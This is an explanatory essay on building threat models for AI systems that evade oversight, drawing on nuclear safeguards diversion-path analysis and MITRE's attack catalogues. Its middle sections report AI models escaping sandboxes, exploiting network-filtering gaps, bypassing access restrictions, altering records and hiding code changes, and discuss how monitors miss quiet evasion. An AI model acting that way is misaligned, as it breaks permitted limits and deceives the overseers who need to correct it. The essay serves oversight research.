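# Listing the ways a misaligned AI could evade oversight before it happens: what nuclear safeguards analysis offers

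## Why analysts list threats that have not happened

Threat modelling means working out how a system could be harmed before it happens, including who or what might cause the harm, by which steps, and what would stop or reveal the attempt. The written result is called a threat model. Developers of advanced AI need threat models in which the attacker may be the AI system itself, and they have few real attacks of that kind to study. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar shortage for decades, since they have to anticipate how a country, or someone inside a plant, could take material for a bomb, although confirmed cases are rare. They derive the possible routes from a description of the plant or the country, rank them, and look for the traces each route would leave.

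### When the attacker is the AI system

Oversight of an AI system is whatever people do to learn how it behaves and to correct or stop it, such as testing it before release, reading its outputs, logging its actions and limiting what it can reach. A system is misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Misalignment can be open, as when a chatbot flatters everyone who talks to it. Scheming is hidden misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, includes scheming among seven proposed indicators of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

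One response to scheming is to try to train it away, but AI control assumes that training may have failed. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that AI companies should have safety measures that prevent unacceptable outcomes even if their models are misaligned and try to defeat those measures. The speaker in the talk *AI Control* points out that threat modelling then depends on what a model can do rather than whether it is scheming, which is much harder to find out.

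In *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of research priorities in AI safety, the Singapore AI Safety Institute judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers do test for some of the relevant behaviours, such as whether a model can copy itself to new machines or resists being shut down. These experiments give early evidence about single capabilities under particular conditions, but they do not show how a model would combine those capabilities against a real company's defences.

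A period without incidents is weak evidence that safeguards work. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a condition in which an advanced system already has the capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a disaster, and only a trigger is missing. An observer who sees no incident cannot tell whether the safeguards are working or the trigger has not come yet. Apollo Research therefore concludes that assurance would have to come in advance. The argument is sound, but it does not specify what evidence could provide that assurance, which depends heavily on how analysts draw up their list of threats.

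### Two ways to build a threat list

Analysts can list threats by collecting the methods that attackers have used. The best-known example is ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that investigators found by studying intrusions. Each method recorded this way was used in a real attack, so nobody has to argue about whether it is possible. But a method enters the catalogue only after somebody has used it and somebody else has noticed. The record of AI systems evading oversight is still short, even after the additions of 2026.

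The alternative is to derive the list from a description of the system. An analyst sets down what the system contains, where each thing is and what can happen to it there, and then searches for sequences of events that end badly. A technical booklet on safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1985) lists what can happen to nuclear material at any facility. The material can leave without a report, enter without a report, move between accounting areas, change its composition, or stay where it is and be put to a forbidden use. These categories come from thinking about what can physically happen to a quantity of metal, powder or liquid, not from a history of thefts. The analyst then applies them to a particular plant's materials and layout, and considers everything from a single large removal to many small ones spread over a year.

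A derived list can therefore include threats that have never occurred, as well as many that never will, and guarding against them takes resources. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes the resulting dilemma for AI: early precautions may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence means neglecting some risks altogether. The Institute recommends structured analysis of risks that have not yet occurred, and notes that such techniques are common in nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control but not yet widely used in AI risk assessment. AI developers also need this analysis to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

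Nuclear safeguards analysts worry about people who want the material and will try to avoid notice, whereas nuclear safety engineers mostly worry about accidents, such as a pump failing or an operator misreading a dial. This makes safeguards closer than safety to AI control, where the analyst also has to allow for an opponent that works around the defences.

### What safeguards are for

The IAEA checks whether states keep their promises about nuclear material. It uses safeguards such as audits of accounts, measurements, seals, cameras and on-site inspections. According to the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, these are meant to assure other countries that a state is honouring its commitments, and to deter states from breaking them by creating a risk of early detection. The agency concedes that it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims for assurance that others find credible. Similarly,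 the operator of a single plant must be able to show that nobody has carried material away.

In 1985 the IAEA believed that almost everyone its inspectors visited was honest. Its booklet said deterrence really mattered in "very few cases, if any", because states sign safeguards agreements voluntarily. An inspectorate that planned from that record would hardly inspect at all. The IAEA instead assumed, as a working hypothesis, that diversion has a low but non-zero probability in every country. It compared this to airport security, where staff treat each bag as if it might hold a forbidden item without suspecting the passenger carrying it.

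On this view, verification means testing hypotheses about diversion. Analysts work out how diversion could take place at a facility and which anomalies it would produce. Inspectors look for these anomalies, such as a damaged seal, a missing item or two records that disagree, because they do not expect to witness the diversion itself. They then trace the cause of each anomaly. Most have innocent causes, typically a mistake in recording or measurement. If inspectors can explain every anomaly and their methods were thorough, the IAEA concludes with high confidence that there was no diversion, but only of the kinds it had considered.

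The IAEA's annual findings reflect a related limit. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the 190 states under safeguards that year had both a comprehensive agreement, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared. The stronger conclusion requires the agency to have found no indication, anywhere in the country, of nuclear work that the state should have declared but did not.

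### The inspectors' vocabulary

Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion is the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors do not have to find out what anyone wanted the material for. Inside a plant, diversion means removing material from its permitted place or use.

A path is a sequence of steps that leads to an outcome the overseer wants to prevent. In one example from the IAEA's glossary, a state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared plant without reporting the work, and converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared location. Diversion path analysis is a structured search for ways someone could take material from a facility or misuse the facility, and for what would reveal it. Acquisition path analysis extends the search to a whole country and every technically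 plausible route to weapons-usable material. Analysts do not judge whether the state intends to follow any of these routes, much as AI control sets aside whether a model is scheming. *Development of a Safeguards approach* explains that the IAEA then sets technical objectives, or detection tasks, for the steps along a path. Detecting one step may be enough to expose the whole path.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 20 tonnes for thorium, which needs far more processing. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

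Detection time is how long inspectors have to detect a step before the path reaches its end. It depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium in metallic form, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore check materials more often if a state could convert them faster. In 1985 the longest interval between checks was about four weeks for unirradiated plutonium and twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

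Inspectors can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a finding that material is missing when none is. Non-detection is a failure to raise an alarm when somebody takes a step on a path. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the books never balance exactly because no instrument is perfect, and inspectors who treated every small gap as a loss would accuse honest operators. Better measurement reduces both errors, but with a given set of instruments, inspectors can reduce false alarms only by tolerating larger gaps, which makes them more likely to overlook real losses. For planning, the IAEA in 1985 used a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent and a false alarm probability below 5 per cent.

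These probabilities translate directly into work. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the number of items that inspectors must check in a store:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in the store, β is the non-detection probability that the inspectorate will accept, and D is the smallest number of items that together hold the amount of concern. Take a store of 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. Four containers make up a significant quantity, so D is 4. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing all four, they must check 53 containers. If they accept a 50 per cent chance, 16 are enough. (The formula assumes that a measurement always recognises a container with material missing.)

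This arithmetic does not determine what β ought to be. The IAEA acknowledged in 1985 that it could not deduce such values from physics alone and had chosen them by technical and political judgement. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, traces the numbers to 1977, when an advisory group offered them to the agency as provisional guidelines and explicitly not as requirements. The numbers have still been useful, because analysts who disagree about a path can use them to argue about the same quantities.

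### Three questions for any threat list

Lists of threats come in many formats, and a catalogue of hacking methods looks nothing like a diagram of a fuel plant. Three questions make them comparable:

1. How do analysts generate the list?
2. How do they rank its entries?
3. How would anyone learn that an entry is missing?

Analysts can generate a list of threats from a record of incidents, a description of the system, the imagination of experts, or some mixture. It also matters whether their procedure is definite enough for somebody else to repeat. If two teams start from the same description and produce very different lists, the lists reflect the teams more than the system. Analysts who work from a description will also miss whatever it omits. For example, if the plan of a building leaves out a door, no path derived from the plan will go through that door.

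Threats are hardest to rank when there are few past cases. An insurer can rank burglaries by how often they happen, but an analyst of events that have never happened must use other measures, such as how much damage a threat would do, how difficult or quick it would be to carry out, and how likely it is to escape notice. The IAEA prioritizes its technical objectives so that it can concentrate effort where it matters most for safeguards. For AI, Apollo Research calls for threat models specific to each deployment and for tests before release that match them. The same threats may rank differently for an AI system in a power grid than for one in a research laboratory. Inspectors and testers spend their time according to the ranking, so a threat that analysts wrongly rank near the bottom may get little more attention than one they never thought of.

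A list of threats is complete if it leaves out no path that matters, and completeness is the hardest property to check. An unlisted path has no technical objective attached to it, and no inspector is looking for the anomalies it would cause. The lack of reported anomalies then looks the same as successful oversight, as it did before inspectors learned of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. Testing can reveal missing paths but cannot show that the list is complete. The Singapore AI Safety Institute points out that the worst behaviour testers find in an AI system is a lower bound on the worst it could do, so evaluations tend to underestimate the danger. It cites OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025, which reportedly failed to identify excessive flattery in the model GPT-4o. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

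## Catalogues of observed attacks and the record of AI incidents

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a free public database of hackers' methods. AI developers could easily copy its format to describe how AI systems evade oversight. Filling such a database would be harder, because the format depends on a steady supply of observed cases.

### How ATT&CK is organised

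ATT&CK has separate parts for company networks, mobile phones and industrial control systems. Each part is a table whose columns are tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage of an attack, such as getting a first foothold or stealing passwords. Under each tactic, MITRE lists techniques for achieving it, and it divides many of these into sub-techniques. For example, the technique "Develop Capabilities" covers attackers who make their own tools, and one of its sub-techniques is writing malware.

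Every technique has an identification number and its own page, where MITRE names hacking groups that have used it and the software involved. The page also lists mitigations, which are defensive measures such as asking for a second proof of identity at login. Mitigations were free text in early versions, but MITRE turned them into standard categories in July 2019 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2019), so a defender can now look up every technique that a given measure helps against.

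MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release notes for version 20 of 13 October, lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations in the part for company networks. A year earlier, the notes for version 18 in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 14 tactics, 216 techniques, 475 sub-techniques and the same 44 mitigations. The extra tactic appeared because MITRE split "Defense Evasion" in two in April, not because of a new kind of attack. The number of techniques grew by only about 5 per cent, which suggests that human intruders mostly reuse known methods. A catalogue of past attacks stays useful for as long as they do.

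MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". MITRE adds a technique when it has evidence that attackers have used it, usually a published report of an intrusion.

Defenders trust the list largely because of this rule. A security manager who asks for money to block a technique can name groups that have used it. Two companies that investigate similar intrusions can also compare notes by technique number, without first agreeing on names. MITRE, which publishes ATT&CK, calls it a "global gold standard". The AI company Anthropic gave better evidence of its standing in 2026, when it chose ATT&CK to classify a year of attacks by its own users.

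The same rule means that entries come after the attacks they describe. Version 20, for example, added entries on attacks against US water utilities and on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE does not rank techniques by how dangerous they are, and it usually learns that one is missing when investigators find an intruder using it. Most companies can tolerate this delay because someone else is likely to be the first victim, but an AI developer whose own system is the attacker may well be the first victim itself.

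### ATLAS and laboratory evidence

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. The data file for release 2026.07 (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026) contains 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and the other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack tailored to it.

ATLAS is growing much faster than ATT&CK. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By February 2026 it had 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to an independent guide, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). MITRE now updates the catalogue every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), so today's totals are probably higher. Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* also describes a project in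 which 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped MITRE add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

MITRE admits techniques to ATLAS on weaker evidence than it requires for ATT&CK, and since September 2025 it has labelled each one with a maturity level. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked on a realistic system in a demonstration or a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers. "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. A defender who wants something close to ATT&CK's standard can filter the table to show only realized techniques.

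The labels describe how strong the evidence for a technique is, which can differ greatly from how easy or dangerous the technique is. MITRE rates collecting a company's public AI materials as Realized, but it rates one form of this, collecting public datasets, only as Demonstrated. It rates reading conference papers by the company's researchers only as Feasible, even though an attacker can easily do this, so "Feasible" does not mean "unlikely".

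MITRE accepts laboratory results, so it can list some attacks before they harm anyone, but only those that researchers have happened to think of and try. The tactics in ATLAS are also those of an adversary attacking an AI system or the organisation that runs it, which is a different problem from oversight. AI agents appear as attractive targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

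### People who attack with the help of AI

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tested ATT&CK on attacks in which people had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, they studied 832, chosen because they knew enough about what the users had done. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 of that version's tactics and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques.

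Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69 per cent of the accounts sought help developing tools, nearly always malware, and 84 per cent sought help evading defences. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used the model for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise may come from better detection.

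The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to its risk score, with a correlation of only 0.27, although security analysts often judge attackers by that number. The clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The attackers, who broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries, had built software around Claude that let it carry out one stage after another and decide for itself what to examine next. People set the direction and kept control of the final theft of data.

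All 13,873 observations matched some ATT&CK category, but version 18 had no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack, changes course in the middle or acts without human intervention. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing the matter with MITRE. The method may partly explain why every observation matched, since analysts who extract ATT&CK techniques from a summary have nowhere to count behaviour that isn't an ATT&CK technique.

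The missing element was a way to describe sequences of techniques. Even a complete list may not show which techniques an attacker could combine, in what order or how fast. Nuclear analysts studying diversion paths treat the whole sequence as the unit of analysis and assign times to its steps. In the espionage campaign, most of the danger came from the combination, order and speed of the techniques.

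The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could reconstruct in detail. It leaves out attackers who disguised their purpose well enough to avoid detection, and those who used other companies' models. So the study gives good evidence of what detected attackers do with Claude, but weaker evidence about attackers in general.

### What AI systems have done themselves

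In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training runs of one type were still on hold.

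Anthropic disclosed similar events on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth case, from January, came to light in August.

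Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used outside services to avoid a limit on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. It nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

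OpenAI's next case came on 20 September, when a research model working on an information-retrieval task got limited internet access from its training sandbox. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, the model tried its search tool and then a search engine, without success, before it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. However, the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

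OpenAI rated this incident as less severe than the earlier ones, but it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also added blocking controls at two separate layers of protection, 北京商报 reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's wider approach, which is to contain models in sandboxes during research, then test their alignment and monitor them closely when deploying them internally.

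### Scheming or getting the task done

In most of these cases, the models seem to have broken rules to get past an obstacle to their task. OpenAI's research model, for example, was supposed to find information, and everything it tried was a way of doing that. A scheming model would have some further aim and would hide it.

Anthropic reached a similar view of its cybersecurity incidents. It identified two recurring problems: biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". The testing partner's mistake gave the models the opportunity, and The Next Web likewise reports that the cause was not a model deciding to break out.

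This conclusion is tentative for three reasons. Anthropic was judging its own models, and partly for that reason it signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. Transcripts are also limited evidence of motive, because a scheming model would try to make its transcripts look like ordinary work. Finally, biased reasoning is ambiguous, since a person who overlooks exactly the facts that would oblige them to stop may be careless or may prefer not to know.

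On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes cases closer to scheming, in which a model pursues a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. In some, agents altered records or hid a change to computer code. Anthropic had earlier found models taking harmful actions in scenarios that involved blackmail and corporate espionage, and it has since reported substantial progress against the blackmail. It presents the newer cases as "concrete anchor points" for threat models that would otherwise be abstract. These cases show that models can conceal what they do, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

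For some purposes the motive hardly matters. The IAEA counts removal of material "for purposes unknown" as diversion, and a developer can likewise treat an escape from a sandbox as an escape whatever the motive. The September case also shows that training penalties do not reliably prevent escapes. According to 北京商报, the model's training already penalised this kind of escape, and OpenAI decided to start a new run with further measures instead of resuming the old one.

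Motive matters a great deal for prediction, though. A task-driven model breaks rules when they keep it from getting the result, so its developer can look for violations wherever a task is hard and a shortcut is available. A scheming model would decide when to break rules mainly by whether anyone was likely to notice, and it might follow every rule for months in the same situations where a task-driven model cheats. A long list of task-driven cases would therefore do little to help predict where a scheming model would act.

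### How detected cases mislead

An incident enters the record only if a model has an opportunity, takes it, and somebody notices. The expected number of recorded cases of any one kind is

R = N × r × d

where N is the number of opportunities, r is the rate at which models take them, and d is the probability that someone detects a case. The record shows R. Developers and regulators mostly want to know r, or the true number of cases, N × r. They can work back to it only if they know d, and estimating that from past events is difficult because the undetected ones are missing.

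The detection probability also differs between kinds of behaviour, which distorts the record further. Suppose, for illustration, that models evade oversight 100 times conspicuously and 100 times quietly, and that overseers detect 90 per cent of the conspicuous cases but 5 per cent of the quiet ones. The record will then contain 90 conspicuous cases and 5 quiet ones. A reader would conclude that about 95 per cent of evasion is conspicuous, when the true share is half. More years of the same monitoring would add cases to the record but would not correct this error.

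Detection times varied widely in the 2026 incidents. A monitor caught OpenAI's research model within 15 minutes, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. Victims did not reliably notice the incidents either. 北京商报 reports that two companies affected by Anthropic's models noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. These delays cover only cases that were eventually found, so their average will make detection look faster than it is.

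The record also depends on how often models had an opportunity to break out. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents occurred in tests from one outside partner, in a sandbox that had a connection it should not have had. Three cases in 141,000 test runs is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Neither figure measures how likely a model is to break out when it can, because an unknown number of the runs and transcripts offered no way out. Now that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and OpenAI has blocked the gap in its network filtering, reports of this kind should become rarer. That would be a gain in safety, but it would not show that the models' tendencies had changed.

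Developers also improve their monitoring in response to what they have found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations and found no model breaking out of its own sandbox to reach forbidden systems, though models had made use of several configuration mistakes. These measures are sensible and make a repeat of the summer's incidents less likely. But they mainly improve detection of behaviour that developers already know about, so newly recorded incidents are likely to resemble earlier ones.

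The Stack reported that Google DeepMind published an ATT&CK-style taxonomy for rogue AI in 2026, as part of a roadmap that relies heavily on forecasts of future capabilities. Analysts who fill such a list from forecasts can include behaviour that nobody has yet observed, but they give up the rule that makes ATT&CK credible, which is that entries come from observed attacks. They therefore need another way to justify each entry and to search for the ones they have missed.

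## The 1978 handbook for finding theft paths in a nuclear plant

Goodwin, Schleter and Maltese (1978) used the details of a working plant to justify each threat they listed in the *Diversion Path Analysis Handbook*. Their method has a small team go through the plant area by area and ask how an employee could steal plutonium or enriched uranium there, and how soon anybody would notice. The three worked at the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, and wrote for the Department of Energy, which wanted to compare its nuclear plants and decide which most needed money for better safeguards.

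The handbook's scope is much narrower than that of the IAEA's country-wide acquisition path analysis. Goodwin and colleagues consider only people who are allowed into the area where the material is and who rely on stealth or deceit. They leave out armed attack, sabotage and the deliberate scattering of radioactive material. They also assume that the guards and the detectors at the gate will fail to notice stolen material on its way out, so that the team can see how well the plant's accounts and its controls over material would work on their own as a second line of defence. They count material as diverted once it has left its authorised place, even if it is still inside the building.

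Every analysis also has to assume how much material is stolen. The Department of Energy set this amount at 500 grams for plutonium metal, one-sixteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity, and at 1,500 grams of uranium-235 for enriched uranium metal. *Practicality of Diversion Path Analysis* (Murphey and Schleter, 1974) had earlier explained the plutonium figure as a tenth of what might be enough for a crude explosive. It also justified the figure by citing the cost of precise measurement and the normal fluctuations of the process, so the threshold partly reflects what a plant could practically detect.

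### The team and its five steps

Two or three people from the plant carry out the analysis, as a full-time job until they finish. They need technical backgrounds, and Goodwin and colleagues care more that they know the process than that they know the method, which they regard as easy to learn. The team works in five steps:

1. Gather information from floor plans, manuals, blank forms, recent production data and interviews.
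2. Divide the process into areas and describe who controls the material in each.
3. Take the thief's point of view and look for ways to remove material from each area.
4. Compile the results and propose changes to the plant's safeguards.
5. Write up the analysis for the plant's managers and the Department of Energy.

The quality of the third step depends heavily on the first two, so the members tour the plant several times, correct outdated floor plans and write down where operators depart from the manuals. They use eleven worksheets with questions such as who keeps the blank forms and how long a laboratory takes to return a result. After a trial at a working plant, Murphey and Schleter had also concluded that the validity of an analysis depends critically on knowing what staff actually do, which may differ from what the manuals prescribe.

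No member of the team may ever analyse their own functions. This rule often excludes the people who know a process best, because they are the ones under analysis. The trial team of 1974 consisted of the area's process engineer, its foreman and a representative of the plant's safeguards office. The engineer and the foreman knew the work so well that they could dismiss many paths on the spot, typically with a remark beginning "you wouldn't do that because". By 1978 the foreman was on the list of potential thieves, which would rule out a foreman's place on a team that analysed the same area. An independent team therefore has to get much of its knowledge by interviewing the people under analysis.

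### One decision maker for each area

To describe a process, the team first divides it into unit processes, which are small segments where material changes form, a flow starts, ends or merges with another, or someone generates important accounting data. For each segment, the team records how much material moves, how often, and how much the amounts vary between batches. Some flows have no records, especially those of material returned for reuse, so the team estimates them and notes how uncertain the estimate is.

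It then groups the unit processes into operational areas. In each area, one person, the decision maker, controls the material, the information about it and the work on it. Two people who have to keep each other in view while they work count as a single decision maker. Goodwin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary production line that turns plutonium bars into buttons, with a receiving box, a chopping box, a casting box and a vault. The first two boxes are separate areas unless the same operator runs both. In that case they form one area, and the team no longer needs to record what passes between them.

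The boundaries therefore follow responsibility, regardless of where the walls are. This is useful because material and paperwork change hands at a boundary, which gives a second person a chance to notice a problem. Inside an area, the decision maker may be the only person who would know about one.

A single analysis should cover no more than ten to twelve operators who handle the material, so that the team can keep all the details in mind. Managers should divide a larger process at a point where the plant already measures the material, or at least where staff can identify each item. Otherwise a loss near the dividing line could belong to either analysis.

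### How a few attributes produce 16 paths

The team starts its search from a list of 16 general diversion paths that the Department of Energy gave every plant. Each path is a combination of a few attributes.

One attribute is the type of insider. An "embezzler" is responsible for the material and some of its records. A "thief" is allowed to enter the wider area but lacks at least one of the embezzler's authorisations. Guards, maintenance workers and safety staff can fall into this group. The last type is a pair of colluding insiders, at least one of whom is an embezzler.

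Another attribute is whether the insider leaves the records unchanged, falsifies them or alters them. The handbook uses "falsify" for records the insider is responsible for filling in, and "alter" for data that someone else has recorded. The last attribute is whether the insider puts a substitute in place of the stolen material.

An embezzler has three options for handling the records and two for the removal, which makes six paths. A thief doesn't fill in records and so can't falsify them, which leaves two options of each kind and four paths. Two colluding insiders also have six paths. The table gives the weight of each path, which is higher for easier paths.

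| Records and removal | Embezzler | Thief | Two insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records unchanged, no substitute | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Records falsified, no substitute | 0.875 | – | 0.219 |
| Records altered, no substitute | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Records unchanged, substitute | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Records falsified, substitute | 0.700 | – | 0.175 |
| Records altered, substitute | 0.480 | 0.240 | 0.120 |

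Each path's weight is the product of several factors. Unchanged records have a factor of 1.0, falsified records 0.875 and altered records 0.6. A substitute has a factor of 0.8. A path has half the weight if it involves a thief rather than an embezzler, and collusion multiplies the weight by 0.25. Path 16, in the bottom right-hand corner, involves altered records, a substitute and collusion, so its weight is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.12.

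Because the list is built by combining attributes, an outsider can confirm that no combination is missing, which is impossible with a list from a brainstorming session. But this check covers only the attributes the Department chose. The list has no path for two or three people colluding, for example. The 1974 trial had allowed for groups of up to ten, although it gave a group of four a weight of only about 0.037.

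### The score and the cut-off

A path's weight describes how complicated the theft would be. To decide whether a team must look at it in a particular place, Goodwin and colleagues multiply it by two further numbers:

S = W × M × D

Here W is the weight from the table, M is the attractiveness of the material, and D allows for the number of removals. If S is below 0.1, the team may ignore the path.

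Attractiveness depends on the type of material, its physical and chemical form, and the radiation a thief would face. Plutonium metal that gives off little radiation has an attractiveness of 1.0, a nitrate solution 0.8 and a complete fuel assembly 0.4. Uranium ore scores zero, as does anything whose surface radiation exceeds 25 rem an hour. For metal, path 16 keeps its full score of 0.12 and the team has to consider it. For a nitrate solution, the score falls to 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096, just below the cut-off, and the team may leave the path out.

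As the material becomes less attractive, fewer paths remain. All 16 remain at an attractiveness of 0.9, 13 at 0.5 and eight at 0.3. None of the eight paths left at 0.3 involves collusion, because the easiest path for two people scores only 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. A team that studies moderately unattractive material will therefore assume that every thief acts alone, without having discussed it.

The factor D applies when an insider collects the full amount in N equal removals:

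D = 1 / √N

Two removals give a factor of about 0.71, and 25 removals give a factor of 0.2. The factor falls because each removal is another task and another chance of discovery, although small losses are also the hardest to detect. For a thief who leaves the records unchanged and no substitute behind, 25 removals of metal lower the score to exactly 0.1, and the analysis excludes thefts spread over more removals than that. It excludes path 16 if the theft takes even two removals. Goodwin and colleagues do not apply the same reasoning to paperwork. They assume that falsifying a form repeatedly is about as difficult as falsifying it once.

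### How soon somebody would notice

The team then uses the general paths to find specific ones. It asks whether the decision maker in the first area could remove the material by the first general path and still achieve the first of four concealment aims. The aims range from getting away before anyone discovers the loss to leaving a loss that nobody can trace to any part of the plant. The team repeats the question for the other aims, paths, areas and materials. For one material, four areas, all 16 paths and all four aims, it asks up to 256 questions, some of which have several answers.

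Goodwin and colleagues make no assumptions about the thief's intelligence, motives or rationality, except that the thief expects to succeed. They need not estimate how likely anyone is to try. For each specific path, the team records on a worksheet the first abnormal situation that is guaranteed to occur, the person who will observe it, the longest time this could take and any innocent cause that would look the same. If possible, it adds an inexpensive change that would block the path or reveal it sooner.

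When the team finds no path, it writes "NP" on the worksheet and explains why. It does the same for ideas it rejects because somebody would notice before the material was gone. Years later, a new team can see whether the old one overlooked a possibility or considered it and ruled it out. If the old team rejected a path because of a locked door and the plant has since removed the lock, the new team knows it has to reconsider that path.

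The handbook sorts paths into six classes by how long it would take somebody to notice the abnormal situation. In class 1 the diversion is impossible, or somebody catches the thief in the act. Class 2 means detection within a day, class 3 within two to seven days, class 4 within eight to 30 days, class 5 after more than 30 days, and class 6 never. A path is "covered" if somebody would observe an abnormal situation within one day. This limit is much stricter than the IAEA's planning times for states. The Department of Energy was dealing with a thief whom the police might still catch, and Murphey and Schleter had chosen 24 hours partly with a view to recovering the material.

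The clock stops when somebody observes the abnormal situation, whether or not that person suspects theft, so "covered" does not mean that anyone would recognise the theft. For example, a foreman who sees a low production yield every month will probably blame the latest one on an operator's mistake. Murphey and Schleter recognised this problem and advised managers to review how often each abnormal situation arises and to change the controls if innocent causes produce it too often.

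The worksheets also have no place to record the probability that a check will miss a theft. If a check is due within a day, the team counts on it to work, although the person responsible may be tired or trust a colleague too much. Later analysts of insider theft borrowed methods from the study of operator errors in nuclear power plants to estimate how reliably staff notice signs of theft.

### From paths to repairs

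The method is meant to help block theft paths as well as find them. A computer program sorts the worksheets by potential thief, observer, detection time and abnormal situation. The team first presents the cheap changes to the plant's managers, who may have good reasons to refuse some of them. For example, a rule that a foreman must repeat an operator's measurement could break a union agreement or hold up production.

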